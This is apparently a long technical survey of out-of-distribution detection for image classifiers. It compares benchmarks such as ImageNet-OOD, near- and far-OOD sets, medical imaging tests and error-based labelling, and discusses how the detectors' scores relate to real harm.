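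Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 0.10 for most methods. Maximum softmax probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on near-OOD images and from 0.85 to 0.72 on far-OOD images. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 0.73 to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors are likely to flag familiar objects that merely look different. They consider this a fault because a person would not call a blurred dog something new, and because a classifier that declines to answer whenever the detector flags an image would discard correct answers.

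The full-spectrum label comes closer to what an operator needs because it penalises alarms on some harmless changes, but it treats every covariate shift as harmless. Including the shifted images lowers the classifier's listed accuracy from 76% to 54%, so the classifier misclassifies nearly half of the images that now count as familiar. Some of the alarms that lowered the detectors' scores may therefore have been useful, and the AUROC does not separate them from alarms on images of blurred dogs that the classifier still recognised.

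### New classes without a new look

A new dataset usually differs from the training set in both its classes and its visual style. iNaturalist contains only wildlife, photographed in a distinct style, so a detector can separate it from ImageNet by subject or by style, and the AUROC doesn't show which it used. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built ImageNet-OOD, which differs from ImageNet in its classes and as little else as possible.

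Yang and colleagues started from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes come from, so that all the images had been collected in the same way. ImageNet-21K arranges its classes by WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "frozen dessert" sits above "ice cream". They deleted the ImageNet-1K classes and everything above or below them in the tree, because a picture of a frozen dessert may well show ice cream. They also deleted everything under "organism", where the tree is unreliable. For example, it does not place "herbivore" above "cattle".

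A classifier may also learn broader categories than its labels suggest. One trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a familiar animal that looks a bit different. Yang and colleagues used the tree to remove such cases too. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye, rejecting any that people confuse with familiar ones, such as violas with violins, and six more hours looking for mislabelled images. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because the dataset contains no organisms, it cannot measure how a detector would react to an unfamiliar animal on the pavement.

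Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K, and averaged the results over the networks. The table gives AUROCs for five of the detectors. The familiar images are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns and stylised pictures or sketches of ImageNet classes in the last two. Energy combines all of the classifier's raw outputs into one score, and ViM uses the features in the network's second-to-last layer.

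| Detector | OpenImage-O against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against stylised pictures | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| ASH | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Three of the newer detectors beat maximum softmax probability on OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source. But on ImageNet-OOD, where the images differ mainly in class, none of the nine detectors beat it by as much as 0.01.

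Every value in the last two columns is below 0.5, so a sketch of an object from the classifier's training classes usually gets a higher novelty score than a photograph of an object from a new class. With nearest neighbours, this happens about three times in four.

Newer detectors might pick out sketches more easily only because sketches are further from the training data than the ImageNet-OOD photographs are. To test this, Yang and colleagues used a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, to measure how far each image lay from its nearest ImageNet neighbour. They divided the stylised pictures and the ImageNet-OOD images into 100 groups each by this distance. At similar distances, the newer detectors still picked out the stylised pictures more easily, and the gap was statistically significant for Energy, ViM and a detector called ReAct. The result depends on how that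 one network measures distance, and another network might pair the groups differently.

A second check used five networks with random weights. An untrained network has not seen any data, so any detector attached to it should score about 0.5. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they rated heavily blurred images as novel and noisy or stylised images as familiar. Some of a detector's reaction to how an image looks therefore exists before the network has learned anything.

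### What a zoom does to the score

Yang and colleagues also test a single photograph of an ostrich. A classifier recognised it with nearly 100% confidence, and the detectors scored it as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. The classifier still recognised the ostrich in a zoomed-in version with 98% confidence, but the image fell in the familiarity ranking by 38.4% for ViM and 39.6% for ReAct. (Their main text gives a ReAct drop about one point smaller.) Ranked by the classifier's confidence, the zoomed-in image was still more familiar than 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images.

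The zoom was a benign shift for any system that acts on the predicted class, because it changed neither the correct label nor the classifier's answer. Yet ViM scored only about 62% of the ImageNet-OOD images as more novel than the zoomed ostrich, down from more than 99% before the zoom. Any threshold that caught more than 62% of those images would therefore also flag the zoomed ostrich. A delivery robot could have the same problem if its operator fitted a slightly longer lens. One image cannot show how often this happens, but the averages for sketches and stylised pictures point the same way.

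Labeling images by their dataset can also give a detector a higher score for being less useful. Max-Logit, which uses the classifier's largest raw output, beat maximum softmax probability by 0.007 AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues found that the two methods ranked the novel images almost identically. Max-Logit did better because it rated the ImageNet photographs that the classifier got wrong as more familiar. This raises AUROC because those photographs come from the familiar dataset. An operator would probably want an alarm on them, which is one reason some researchers prefer to label images by whether the classifier gets them right.

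### Other kinds of shift

Detectors that perform equally well on the usual novel dataset can perform quite differently on others. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) kept ImageNet as the familiar data and collected twelve datasets covering five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial attacks (small pixel changes designed to cause mistakes), computer-generated images, corrupted images, and photographs that show two familiar objects. They warn that a system looking for dangerous objects might classify a photograph of a knife next to a hat as a hat and pass it as safe.

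Guille-Escuret and colleagues plot the scores of three detectors: maximum softmax probability, ViM and Mahalanobis distance. All three separate iNaturalist from ImageNet, but their success on the other shifts varies. On a vision transformer, a Mahalanobis detector that averages over all layers scored 0.96 on corrupted images and 0.26 on photographs with two objects. The second score means that it rated a photograph with two objects as more typical of ImageNet than an ordinary one about three times in four. Maximum softmax probability scored 0.79 and 0.72 on the same two tests. The iNaturalist result also depends on the network. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detectors scored only 0.61 to 0.63 on iNaturalist.

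Guille-Escuret and colleagues also report ResNet-50's accuracy on the shifted images, which gives a rough idea of each shift's effect. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 74%. BigGAN and Stable Diffusion are image generators. The last three columns are AUROCs for detecting the shift. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network, and SHE compares the image's features with patterns stored from the training data.

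| Shifted images | Classifier's accuracy | Maximum softmax probability | GradNorm | SHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by BigGAN | 89% | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Strongly brightened | 56% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Generated by Stable Diffusion | 47% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Artificial snow | 16% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Out of focus | 15% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Heavy noise | 6% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

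The classifier is more accurate on BigGAN's images than on real photographs, so they are benign for classification. Yet GradNorm detects them slightly more reliably than it detects the brightened photographs, almost half of which the classifier gets wrong. SHE detects the two sets of generated images equally well, although the classifier makes about five times as many mistakes on one as on the other. Maximum softmax probability, which measures the classifier's own confidence, tracks accuracy much better. Its AUROC rises steadily as accuracy falls, and it scores BigGAN's images as more in-distribution than real photographs.

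Guille-Escuret and colleagues note that some systems need to detect generated images whether or not a classifier can handle them. For a website that wants to keep out faked photographs, a BigGAN image is hazardous because of its origin, so the origin label is the right one.

They also found that detectors ranked in much the same order whether they had to find all the corrupted and attacked images or only those that fooled the classifier, and they suggest that there may be no need to sacrifice one goal for the other. But they applied every corruption at full strength, and three of the four left the classifier with an accuracy of 16% or less. It misclassified nearly all of those images, so the two sets of labels were almost the same. Milder corruption, which leaves many answers correct, would be a harder test of whether the rankings still match.

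Guille-Escuret and colleagues respond to the uneven results by combining detectors. They model how several existing scores vary together on ordinary photographs and flag unusual combinations. On the vision transformer, the combined detector had an average AUROC of 0.84 over the five kinds of shift, compared with 0.78 for the best single detector. It rarely beat the best single detector on any one kind of shift, but it was more consistent across the five. Its score still measures novelty, so it does not help an operator avoid alarms on benign shifts.

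### One score for every kind of novelty

Even if a detector flags every kind of novelty, the operator still has to decide what to do about each alarm, and may want to discard a damaged image but keep a picture of a new object for training. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the detector's score helps with this decision in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, they used five kinds of novel image: CIFAR-10 pictures with an adversarial perturbation, mirrored CIFAR-10 pictures, CIFAR-10 pictures with a black patch over the middle, photographs of butterflies, and handwritten digits.

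With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, ten existing detectors reached average AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network to predict the kind of novelty from a detector's score. Its accuracy was 32% to 53%, depending on the detector, compared with about 20% for guessing among the five kinds. With ImageNet as the familiar dataset, the detectors' AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.65 and the network did no better than guessing, so only the CIFAR-10 results show detectors that are good at detecting novelty but poor at distinguishing its kinds.

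On CIFAR-10, the detectors ranked the kinds of novelty similarly. Butterflies and digits got the highest novelty scores. Mirrored and adversarially perturbed images both scored close to familiar ones, although for an operator the first shift is probably benign and the second hazardous. A classifier will usually still recognise a mirrored lorry, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes the pixels in whichever direction increases the classifier's error.

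Jaziri and colleagues also prove that a better score cannot always solve the problem. They extend the proof by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that no single score can beat chance against every shift. They construct two different shifts that both leave the distribution of scores the same as in training, so the score cannot separate the shifts from the training data or from each other.

Suppose quiet and busy streets are equally common in a delivery robot's training data and the detector gives both the same scores. Halving the weight of busy streets gives a district where one street in three is busy, and halving the weight of quiet streets gives one where two in three are. Injuries may be far more likely in the second district, but the distribution of novelty scores is the same in both. The proof shows that such pairs of shifts exist, but not how common they are. In this construction the detector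 misses both shifts, whereas in the CIFAR-10 experiment the detectors detected most of the novelty but could not separate its different kinds. The experiment is the better guide to practice, though its images were categorised by type and not by harm.

Several scores together contain more information than one. When Jaziri and colleagues gave their network the scores of all ten detectors, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 71%. Their own method, DISC, uses a diffusion model trained to remove noise from images. DISC adds different amounts of noise to an image, restores it with the model, and measures the quality of the restoration in several ways, such as pixel error and texture. It identified the kind of novelty about as well as the ten scores combined on CIFAR-10, and much better on ImageNet (62% against 34%). It also takes more computation than a single score. These accuracies come from a network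 trained on labelled examples of every kind of novelty, so an operator would need examples of hazards to train the network to recognise them.

### The case for origin labels

Researchers built these benchmarks to compare ways of recognising new classes, and for that purpose the source dataset is the right label. Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Lee and colleagues, among others, also tuned their settings on test images. A shared set of datasets, with separate images for tuning, makes it possible to tell whether one method beats another. Yang and colleagues mention that recognising new classes is also useful for collecting data and for updating a model that has to keep learning.

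New classes are also linked to harm, because a classifier cannot correctly label an object outside its classes, so every such image the detector misses leads to a mistake. If all mistakes are equally bad, an origin label works as a hazard label for new classes and takes almost no work to obtain. The link weakens when some mistakes are worse than others. For example, a robot that mistakes a snow-covered bench for another large object still steers around it. Covariate shifts have no such link, since the classifier may still be right, as it was about the ostrich.

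The defence is weaker for claims about safety. Yang and colleagues observe that earlier work on new-class detection was often motivated by preventing model failures, and Zhang and colleagues write that out-of-distribution detection has strong implications for safety-critical applications. However, Yang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that performance on their own dataset, ImageNet-OOD, is a valid indicator for every such application.

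## Novel inputs that resemble the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors tend to do worst on near-OOD inputs, which belong to no class in the training data but closely resemble one. Benchmarks usually report these separately from far-OOD inputs, and some researchers consider them riskier because a classifier is likely to give them a plausible wrong answer. If they are right, a detector's near-OOD score would be better evidence about danger than its average score over all novel inputs. Whether they are right depends on how researchers define "near" and whether the inputs that fit the definition cause more harm than others.

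### What counts as near

One definition uses a hierarchy of classes. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, draw new classes from ImageNet-21K's tree of concepts, as Yang and colleagues did for ImageNet-OOD. They use the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Its difficult half, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images from 980 classes close in meaning to ImageNet's, according to *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026). Wang and colleagues consider CIFAR poorly suited to this approach because its classes have no explicit hierarchy.

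A second definition relies on appearance. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define near-OOD images as images that look like the training images but differ in meaning. They trained an image generator to produce such images by requiring each one to stay close to the training images, as measured by the activations of a pretrained network, and to make several classifiers disagree about its class.

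Nearness can also mean that people confuse the new class with a familiar one. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among ImageNet's labelling errors. They started from 2,597 ImageNet test photographs that earlier annotators could not confidently place in any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators compared each photograph with the classes it was most likely to be confused with, and a third joined them when they disagreed. This left 655 photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. One shows a Denison barb, a striped fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Over half show a close sibling of the originally labelled class, such as another breed or another species of the same genus.

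These definitions of nearness can conflict. A plastic banana looks like a banana but is far from it in a hierarchy of concepts. A chihuahua and a Great Dane are close in that hierarchy but look quite different. Some benchmarks, including OpenOOD v1.5 for its ImageNet sets, judge nearness by how poorly existing detectors perform. Mukhoti and colleagues complain that no measure of nearness is independent of a particular model, though their own generator also depends on several models.

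### The gap between near and far scores

In 2022, Mukhoti and colleagues described the standard CIFAR tests as saturated. The best detector at the time, built on a vision transformer, had an AUROC of about 0.96 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD data, and over 0.995 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the far-OOD data. The two tests use different familiar datasets, so nearness alone does not explain the difference in scores.

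On ImageNet, researchers can keep the familiar data and the network fixed while changing the novel images. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight ImageNet classifiers they tested, and reported the best result for each set of novel images. The "near" and "far" labels for the first six sets follow the usual division, as given in *ClusterMine* (2025). NINCO contains 5,879 hand-checked images. The last column shows the share of novel images that the detector fails to flag when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

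| Novel images | Usual label | Best AUROC | Novel images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 0.998 | 1% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.988 | 6% |
| Textures | Far | 0.941 | 21% |
| NINCO | Near | 0.967 | 17% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Near | 0.962 | 19% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 0.927 | 33% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 0.842 | 65% |

Choosing the best detector after seeing the results makes every row look better than it should. The order of the datasets is still informative, though it doesn't quite match the near and far labels, since Textures is harder than two of the near sets. Errors in the data may partly explain this. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that the older sets, including Textures and SSB-hard, contain some images of ImageNet's own classes, and a detector that correctly accepts one of these images is marked as wrong.

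The gap between near and far images is clearer with weaker networks, but it depends on the detector. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) compares detectors on the ConvNeXt-B network, with SSB-hard and NINCO as the near sets. Maximum softmax probability has an average AUROC of 0.78 on near images and 0.82 on far ones. GEN, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, has 0.83 and 0.90, and the paper's own add-on raises these to 0.85 and 0.92. The Energy score reverses the pattern, with 0.65 on near images and 0.53 on far ones. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports averages of 0.85 and 0.94 for GEN on the same near and far sets.

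### Features that leave out the difference

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the near-OOD problem follows from how classifiers learn. Training encourages a classifier to learn features that separate its training classes from each other, but not features that separate those classes from everything else.

In one experiment, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of test images correctly. When it was given photographs of dogs, its features for them overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Pointed ears or a short muzzle might have distinguished the two animals, but the network only had to distinguish cats from vehicles. A Mahalanobis detector using those features had an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting dogs as out-of-distribution.

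A poor score could also be the fault of the detector, with the necessary information present in the features but badly used. Li and colleagues separate the two causes with what they call an oracle. They take a network's features for familiar and novel images, train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, and test it on images held back from training. No ordinary detector gets to see novel images in advance, so the oracle stands in for the best possible use of the features. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the Mahalanobis detector's error splits into three parts:

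$$1-A_{\text{Maha}} = (1-A_{\text{oracle}}) + (A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{Maha}}) + (A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})$$

The first part is the oracle's error, which Li and colleagues call irreducible. $A_{\text{selected}}$ is the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector when it uses only the feature directions that work best for the given novel dataset, so the second part is the error from including irrelevant directions. The third part is the remaining error.

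Choosing the right directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks trained on ImageNet. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the 32 directions that helped a small vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it much worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist.

One of their examples, which uses a single feature, shows why. Familiar values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and novel values with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model centred on 0 fits the familiar data perfectly and flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left ruins the fit, but the density then falls steadily as values rise, so the highest values look the most novel and the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best any score can achieve here. If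 the novel values had a mean of −2 instead, the shifted model would have an AUROC of 0.08.

The oracle's error falls only slowly as models get larger. DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, still has an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. "Irreducible" is a little strong, because the oracle is linear and uses only the features just before the output. A more flexible classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better.

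Another remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Rozumnyi and colleagues found something similar with models that compare images with words. They scored an image by its similarity to the names of the familiar classes, as a share of its similarity to those names and a list of outside names:

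$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c} e^{\,\text{sim}(x,c)/0.01}}{\sum_{c} e^{\,\text{sim}(x,c)/0.01}+\sum_{m} e^{\,\text{sim}(x,m)/0.01}}$$

Here $c$ runs over the familiar names and $m$ over the outside names, and a low $s$ raises an alarm. When the outside names were near siblings of each class, generated by a language model, the best model missed 51% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k photographs. When they were the correct names of the objects shown, it missed 6%. The second test can't be used as a detector because it needs the correct names in advance, but it shows that the fault lies in the list of names and not in the image features. With Li and colleagues' dogs, the features themselves lack the information. In both cases, a detector does much better if its builder knows beforehand what kind of novelty to look for.

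### Degrees of shift

The 655 photographs took three rounds of human judgement. People can reasonably disagree about whether an African bush elephant is a new class for a classifier that has learned "African elephant". Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the question to the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, replaces the yes-or-no label with measured degrees of semantic shift and covariate shift.

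The measurements come from CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into comparable lists of numbers. Long and colleagues wrote captions that combine a class name with a style, and learned a rotation of CLIP's features under which a new class name mostly changes one half of the list and a new style mostly changes the other. They then applied the rotation to images. An image's semantic shift is its distance, in the class half, from its tenth-nearest neighbour in ImageNet (using the tenth reduces noise). Its covariate shift is measured the same way in the style half. To check the split, they classified ImageNet photographs with each half alone. Accuracy was 67% with the class half and 7% with the style half, compared with 70% for the complete features.

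Long and colleagues sorted about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of each kind of shift and tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. For maximum softmax probability, AUROC rose by about 0.056 with each level of semantic shift, or nearly 0.4 from the lowest to the highest. Most of the other detectors improved similarly. GradNorm and RankFeat gained only 0.013 and 0.008 per level, and Long and colleagues suspect that these two detectors rely on low-level properties that CLIP does not capture. More covariate shift made most detectors slightly worse.

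ImageNet-21K contains few extreme styles, so Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, including paper cut-outs and stained glass. Several detectors gave these images higher novelty scores as the style became more extreme. This agrees with the earlier finding that detectors flag sketches of familiar objects.

A graded scale describes the near-OOD problem better than two bins do, but the score that goes with it is flawed. Long and colleagues rate a detector higher if its AUROC rises more steeply with semantic shift. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 at every level would have a slope of zero and rank below one that climbs from 0.5 to 0.9, although any operator would prefer the first. Ranking by slope assumes that small semantic shifts matter less. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that the levels are approximate, because CLIP's text and image features do not line up perfectly.

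### Similar appearance, different consequences

Small semantic shifts can matter a great deal. An app that identifies edible mushrooms might have a class for the paddy straw mushroom, a common food in Asia, but none for the death cap, which looks similar when young and can kill. The death cap is then a near-OOD input, and the app is likely to label it edible. A pet photo app that files an unfamiliar breed of terrier under a similar breed also makes a near-OOD mistake, but one that might never be noticed.

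Far-OOD inputs vary just as widely in how hazardous they are. If the user points the mushroom app at her own face, it will name some mushroom, but she will know the answer is wrong, so the mistake is harmless. A delivery robot that meets a flooded pavement for the first time also faces something unlike its training data, and it may drive into the water.

In a system that acts on a classifier's answer, the harm is $\ell(a(c), y)$, where $y$ is what the input really is, $c$ is the class the classifier assigns, $a(c)$ is the action that follows, and $\ell$ is the loss. Nearness is how much $y$ resembles $c$, but harm depends on whether the action that suits $c$ also suits $y$. An action chosen for one breed of dog suits most other breeds if the task is sorting photographs, but it may not if the task is recommending a dose of medicine, because collies and some related breeds react badly to a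 common worming drug.

When a novel input resembles the training data, a mistake on it can be harder to notice, because the answer looks plausible and the detector doesn't flag the input. But the mistake often does little harm, because similar things often call for the same treatment. Which effect is stronger depends on the task, and a benchmark that records only class membership cannot measure either.

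### Near and far in medical images

The case for treating near-OOD inputs as the dangerous ones is most plausible in medicine. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) built three benchmarks from 14 medical datasets. They ranked 24 detectors by near-OOD score because they regard near-OOD inputs as high-risk cases in which a missed detection could lead to a misdiagnosis.

| Classifier's task | Near-OOD images | Far-OOD images |
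|---|---|---|
| Tell dividing tumour cells from lookalikes and other tissue | Other cancers, human and canine | Cervical cells and breast samples with different stains |
| Name the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery | Other instruments, bowel surgery, robotic surgery on pigs | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| Tell normal brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease on MRI | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans of the same patients | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

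Their rule for "near" tracks harm more closely than most. They put a dataset in the near group if it differs enough that they would expect unreliable classification, even when the correct labels stay the same, which is why the group includes the CT scans. But the rule still relies on expected errors, and they did not measure how much any error would harm a patient.

For the brain scans, the sets do seem to track clinical risk. The classifier can only output "normal" or "Alzheimer's", so a patient with a tumour gets a wrong answer that a doctor might believe. Someone who uploads a heart scan by mistake would probably notice. The input closer to the training data is therefore the more dangerous one here, as Gutbrod and colleagues suppose.

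In the surgery benchmark, 19 of the 24 detectors scored lower on the far-OOD images than on the near-OOD ones. One of the far-OOD sets may help explain this. In that set, 990 of 1,000 photographs show polyps with no surgical instrument. The classifier has a "no instrument" class, and it assigns this label more confidently to polyp photographs than to ordinary test images. The label is correct for those 990 photographs, but the benchmark counts a miss whenever a detector doesn't flag one. The table gives AUROCs for four of the 24 detectors.

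| Detector | Tumour cells, near | Tumour cells, far | Surgery, near | Surgery, far | Brain scans, near | Brain scans, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Some near-OOD mistakes in surgery look more worrying. The classifier's average confidence was 79% when it labelled instruments from its own test data "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to robotic instruments in pig surgery. The harm still depends on how the label is used. A wrong name is a nuisance in a video archive, but it could injure someone if it guides a surgical robot.

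Whether surgical smoke is hazardous also depends on the task. Gutbrod and colleagues sort frames from the original videos into medium smoke, where the instrument remains clearly distinguishable, and heavy smoke, where it does not, and treat both as covariate shifts. Medium smoke often appears in parts of the picture that contain no instrument, and it barely changes the classifier's features. Most detectors therefore do poorly on these frames, though the smoke is probably benign when the task is naming instruments. Gutbrod and colleagues expect it to matter more for classifying organs, which it could hide.

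MDSEns, the top-ranked detector, measures Mahalanobis distance in every layer of the network. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its scores may mislead. It tunes its weights on both familiar and novel images, and it appears to react mainly to differences in scanning and staining. It separated a canine cancer scanned on other equipment almost perfectly, but did much worse on a human cancer from the same scanner and laboratory as the training data. If the classifier works on images from the new scanner but fails on the new cancer, a pathologist would want the detector to react more to the cancer than to the scanner.

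### What a higher near-OOD score would mean

An improvement on near-OOD benchmarks would mean that detectors mistake fewer unfamiliar classes for familiar ones. The mushroom app needs that ability, since a detector that cannot tell a death cap from a paddy straw mushroom cannot warn users about the death cap.

When some mistakes are more harmful than others, though, the average can hide worse detection of the dangerous cases. For example, 90% of the images in a near-OOD test might show harmless mushroom species and 10% poisonous ones. If a detector's AUROC goes from 0.80 on both groups to 0.95 on the harmless species and 0.55 on the poisonous ones, its average rises to 0.91, even though it has become worse at detecting the poisonous species.

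Raising more alarms on near inputs also has a drawback, because frequent false alarms make a system harder to use and, as the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* points out, clinics mostly see familiar images. The test sets in *OpenMIBOOD* have the opposite balance. In its surgery benchmark, the average shifted set has 59 times as many images as the familiar test set.

Near-OOD benchmarks could measure harm with few changes. Fi-ImageNet-1k records both what each photograph shows and the class that annotators once mistook it for, so an evaluator could rate how harmful each confusion would be and report the most harmful ones separately. The list of outside names could also help detect hazards. The maker of the mushroom app, for example, could add "death cap" to it. If a photograph had a similarity of 0.30 to "paddy straw mushroom" and 0.31 to "death cap", with no other name close, $s$ would be $1/(1+e)$,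 or about 0.27, and the app could raise an alarm. This works only for dangers that someone has thought to list.

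## Labelling inputs by whether the model gets them wrong

An evaluator can also test a detector without deciding which images count as novel. She runs the classifier on images whose correct classes she knows and labels each misclassified image as a positive. She then scores the detector on whether it flags those images, familiar or new. These labels take almost no effort to produce, and they indicate danger better than dataset names do, because a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action.

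### Out-of-model-scope detection

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call this task out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. Let $\Omega(x)$ be the correct answer for an input $x$ and $f(x)$ the model's answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs that it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect OMS detector raises an alarm exactly when $x$ lies outside $\mathcal{D}_f$, whereas a perfect OOD detector raises one exactly when $x$ lies outside $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$, the set of inputs from the same source as the training data. Only the OMS definition depends on the model. Retraining the classifier changes its mistakes and therefore the OMS labels, but not the OOD labels. The same detector can be used for both tasks.

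The set of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differs from the set of inputs the model gets wrong when the model classifies a novel input correctly or a familiar input incorrectly. In the first case, an alarm discards a correct answer. In the second, even a perfect OOD detector lets the error through. If the novel inputs all belong to new classes, the model cannot classify any of them correctly, so only mistakes on familiar inputs make the sets differ.

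$\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ also has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. The images don't show at which step they stop being in-distribution, but at every step each of the classifier's answers is either right or wrong. They mention one unambiguous way to keep the term OOD, which is to apply it to a set of images when the model's accuracy on that set falls below a user-chosen level. That definition applies to a set of inputs and a particular model, so it cannot label a single image.

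### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

To see how much the disagreement matters, Guérin and colleagues took three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers) and paired each with nine shifted ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the familiar images, and three contained adversarial attacks. They tested each of the 27 pairs on two network architectures, for a total of 54 test cases.

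They then simulated a perfect novelty detector, using the known source dataset of each image. They measured its recall of model errors, the share of the classifier's mistakes that it flags. Median recall was below 0.93 across the 18 cases with new classes, and recall was lower still for covariate shifts and attacks. Precision was perfect for new classes but dropped considerably for the other shifts, because the classifier still labelled many of the altered images correctly.

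A short calculation shows where these figures come from. Let $q$ be the share of shifted images in the test, $e$ the classifier's error rate on familiar images and $e'$ its error rate on shifted ones. The ideal novelty detector flags all the shifted images and nothing else, so

$$\text{recall} = \frac{q\,e'}{q\,e' + (1-q)\,e}, \qquad \text{precision} = e'$$

The CIFAR-10 classifier above has an $e$ of about 0.063. When half the test inputs come from new classes, $e'$ is 1 and recall is 0.94. When half are images brightened to the level where accuracy is 55%, recall is 0.88 and precision is only 0.45.

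Recall depends heavily on $q$, and most deployed systems receive a much smaller share of novel inputs than a benchmark contains. If one input in a hundred belonged to a new class, the same ideal detector would catch only 14% of the classifier's mistakes, because the rest would be on ordinary images. The 0.93 figure therefore overstates how well novelty detection would catch mistakes in practice, at least when the classifier makes a fair number of mistakes on familiar data.

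Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, two that use the network's features and four that use its outputs. They ran a statistical test on each pair across the 54 cases to see whether one detector was reliably better. The results differed between the two labels. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them, clearly caught the most positives when the positives were errors, but not when they were novel images. ReAct, which clips the network's largest activations, showed its benefit most clearly under the error label.

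Guille-Escuret and colleagues found similar rankings under both labels, but they used full-strength corruptions. Guérin and colleagues used milder changes and also counted mistakes on familiar images. Neither result shows how large the difference is in general. Guérin and colleagues also set each threshold to best balance precision and recall, which an operator could not do without labelled failures.

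The error label can be used to build detectors as well as to grade them. Most detectors learn what "normal" looks like from all the training images, including a few that the classifier gets wrong. One of the networks in these experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images before fitting Outside-the-Box, its average recall of errors rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, and its precision was 0.68 both before and after.

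### How the softmax baseline fares

If the aim is to catch mistakes, the oldest score in the field turns out to be hard to beat. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, propose that a detector should reject an input when the model's prediction differs from what a person would expect. In practice they take the dataset's label as the expectation, so their test is a form of OMS detection. They set the threshold so that it accepts 95% or 99% of the training images that the classifier gets right, and then count both kinds of failure:

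$$\text{detection error rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers rejected} + \text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers}}$$

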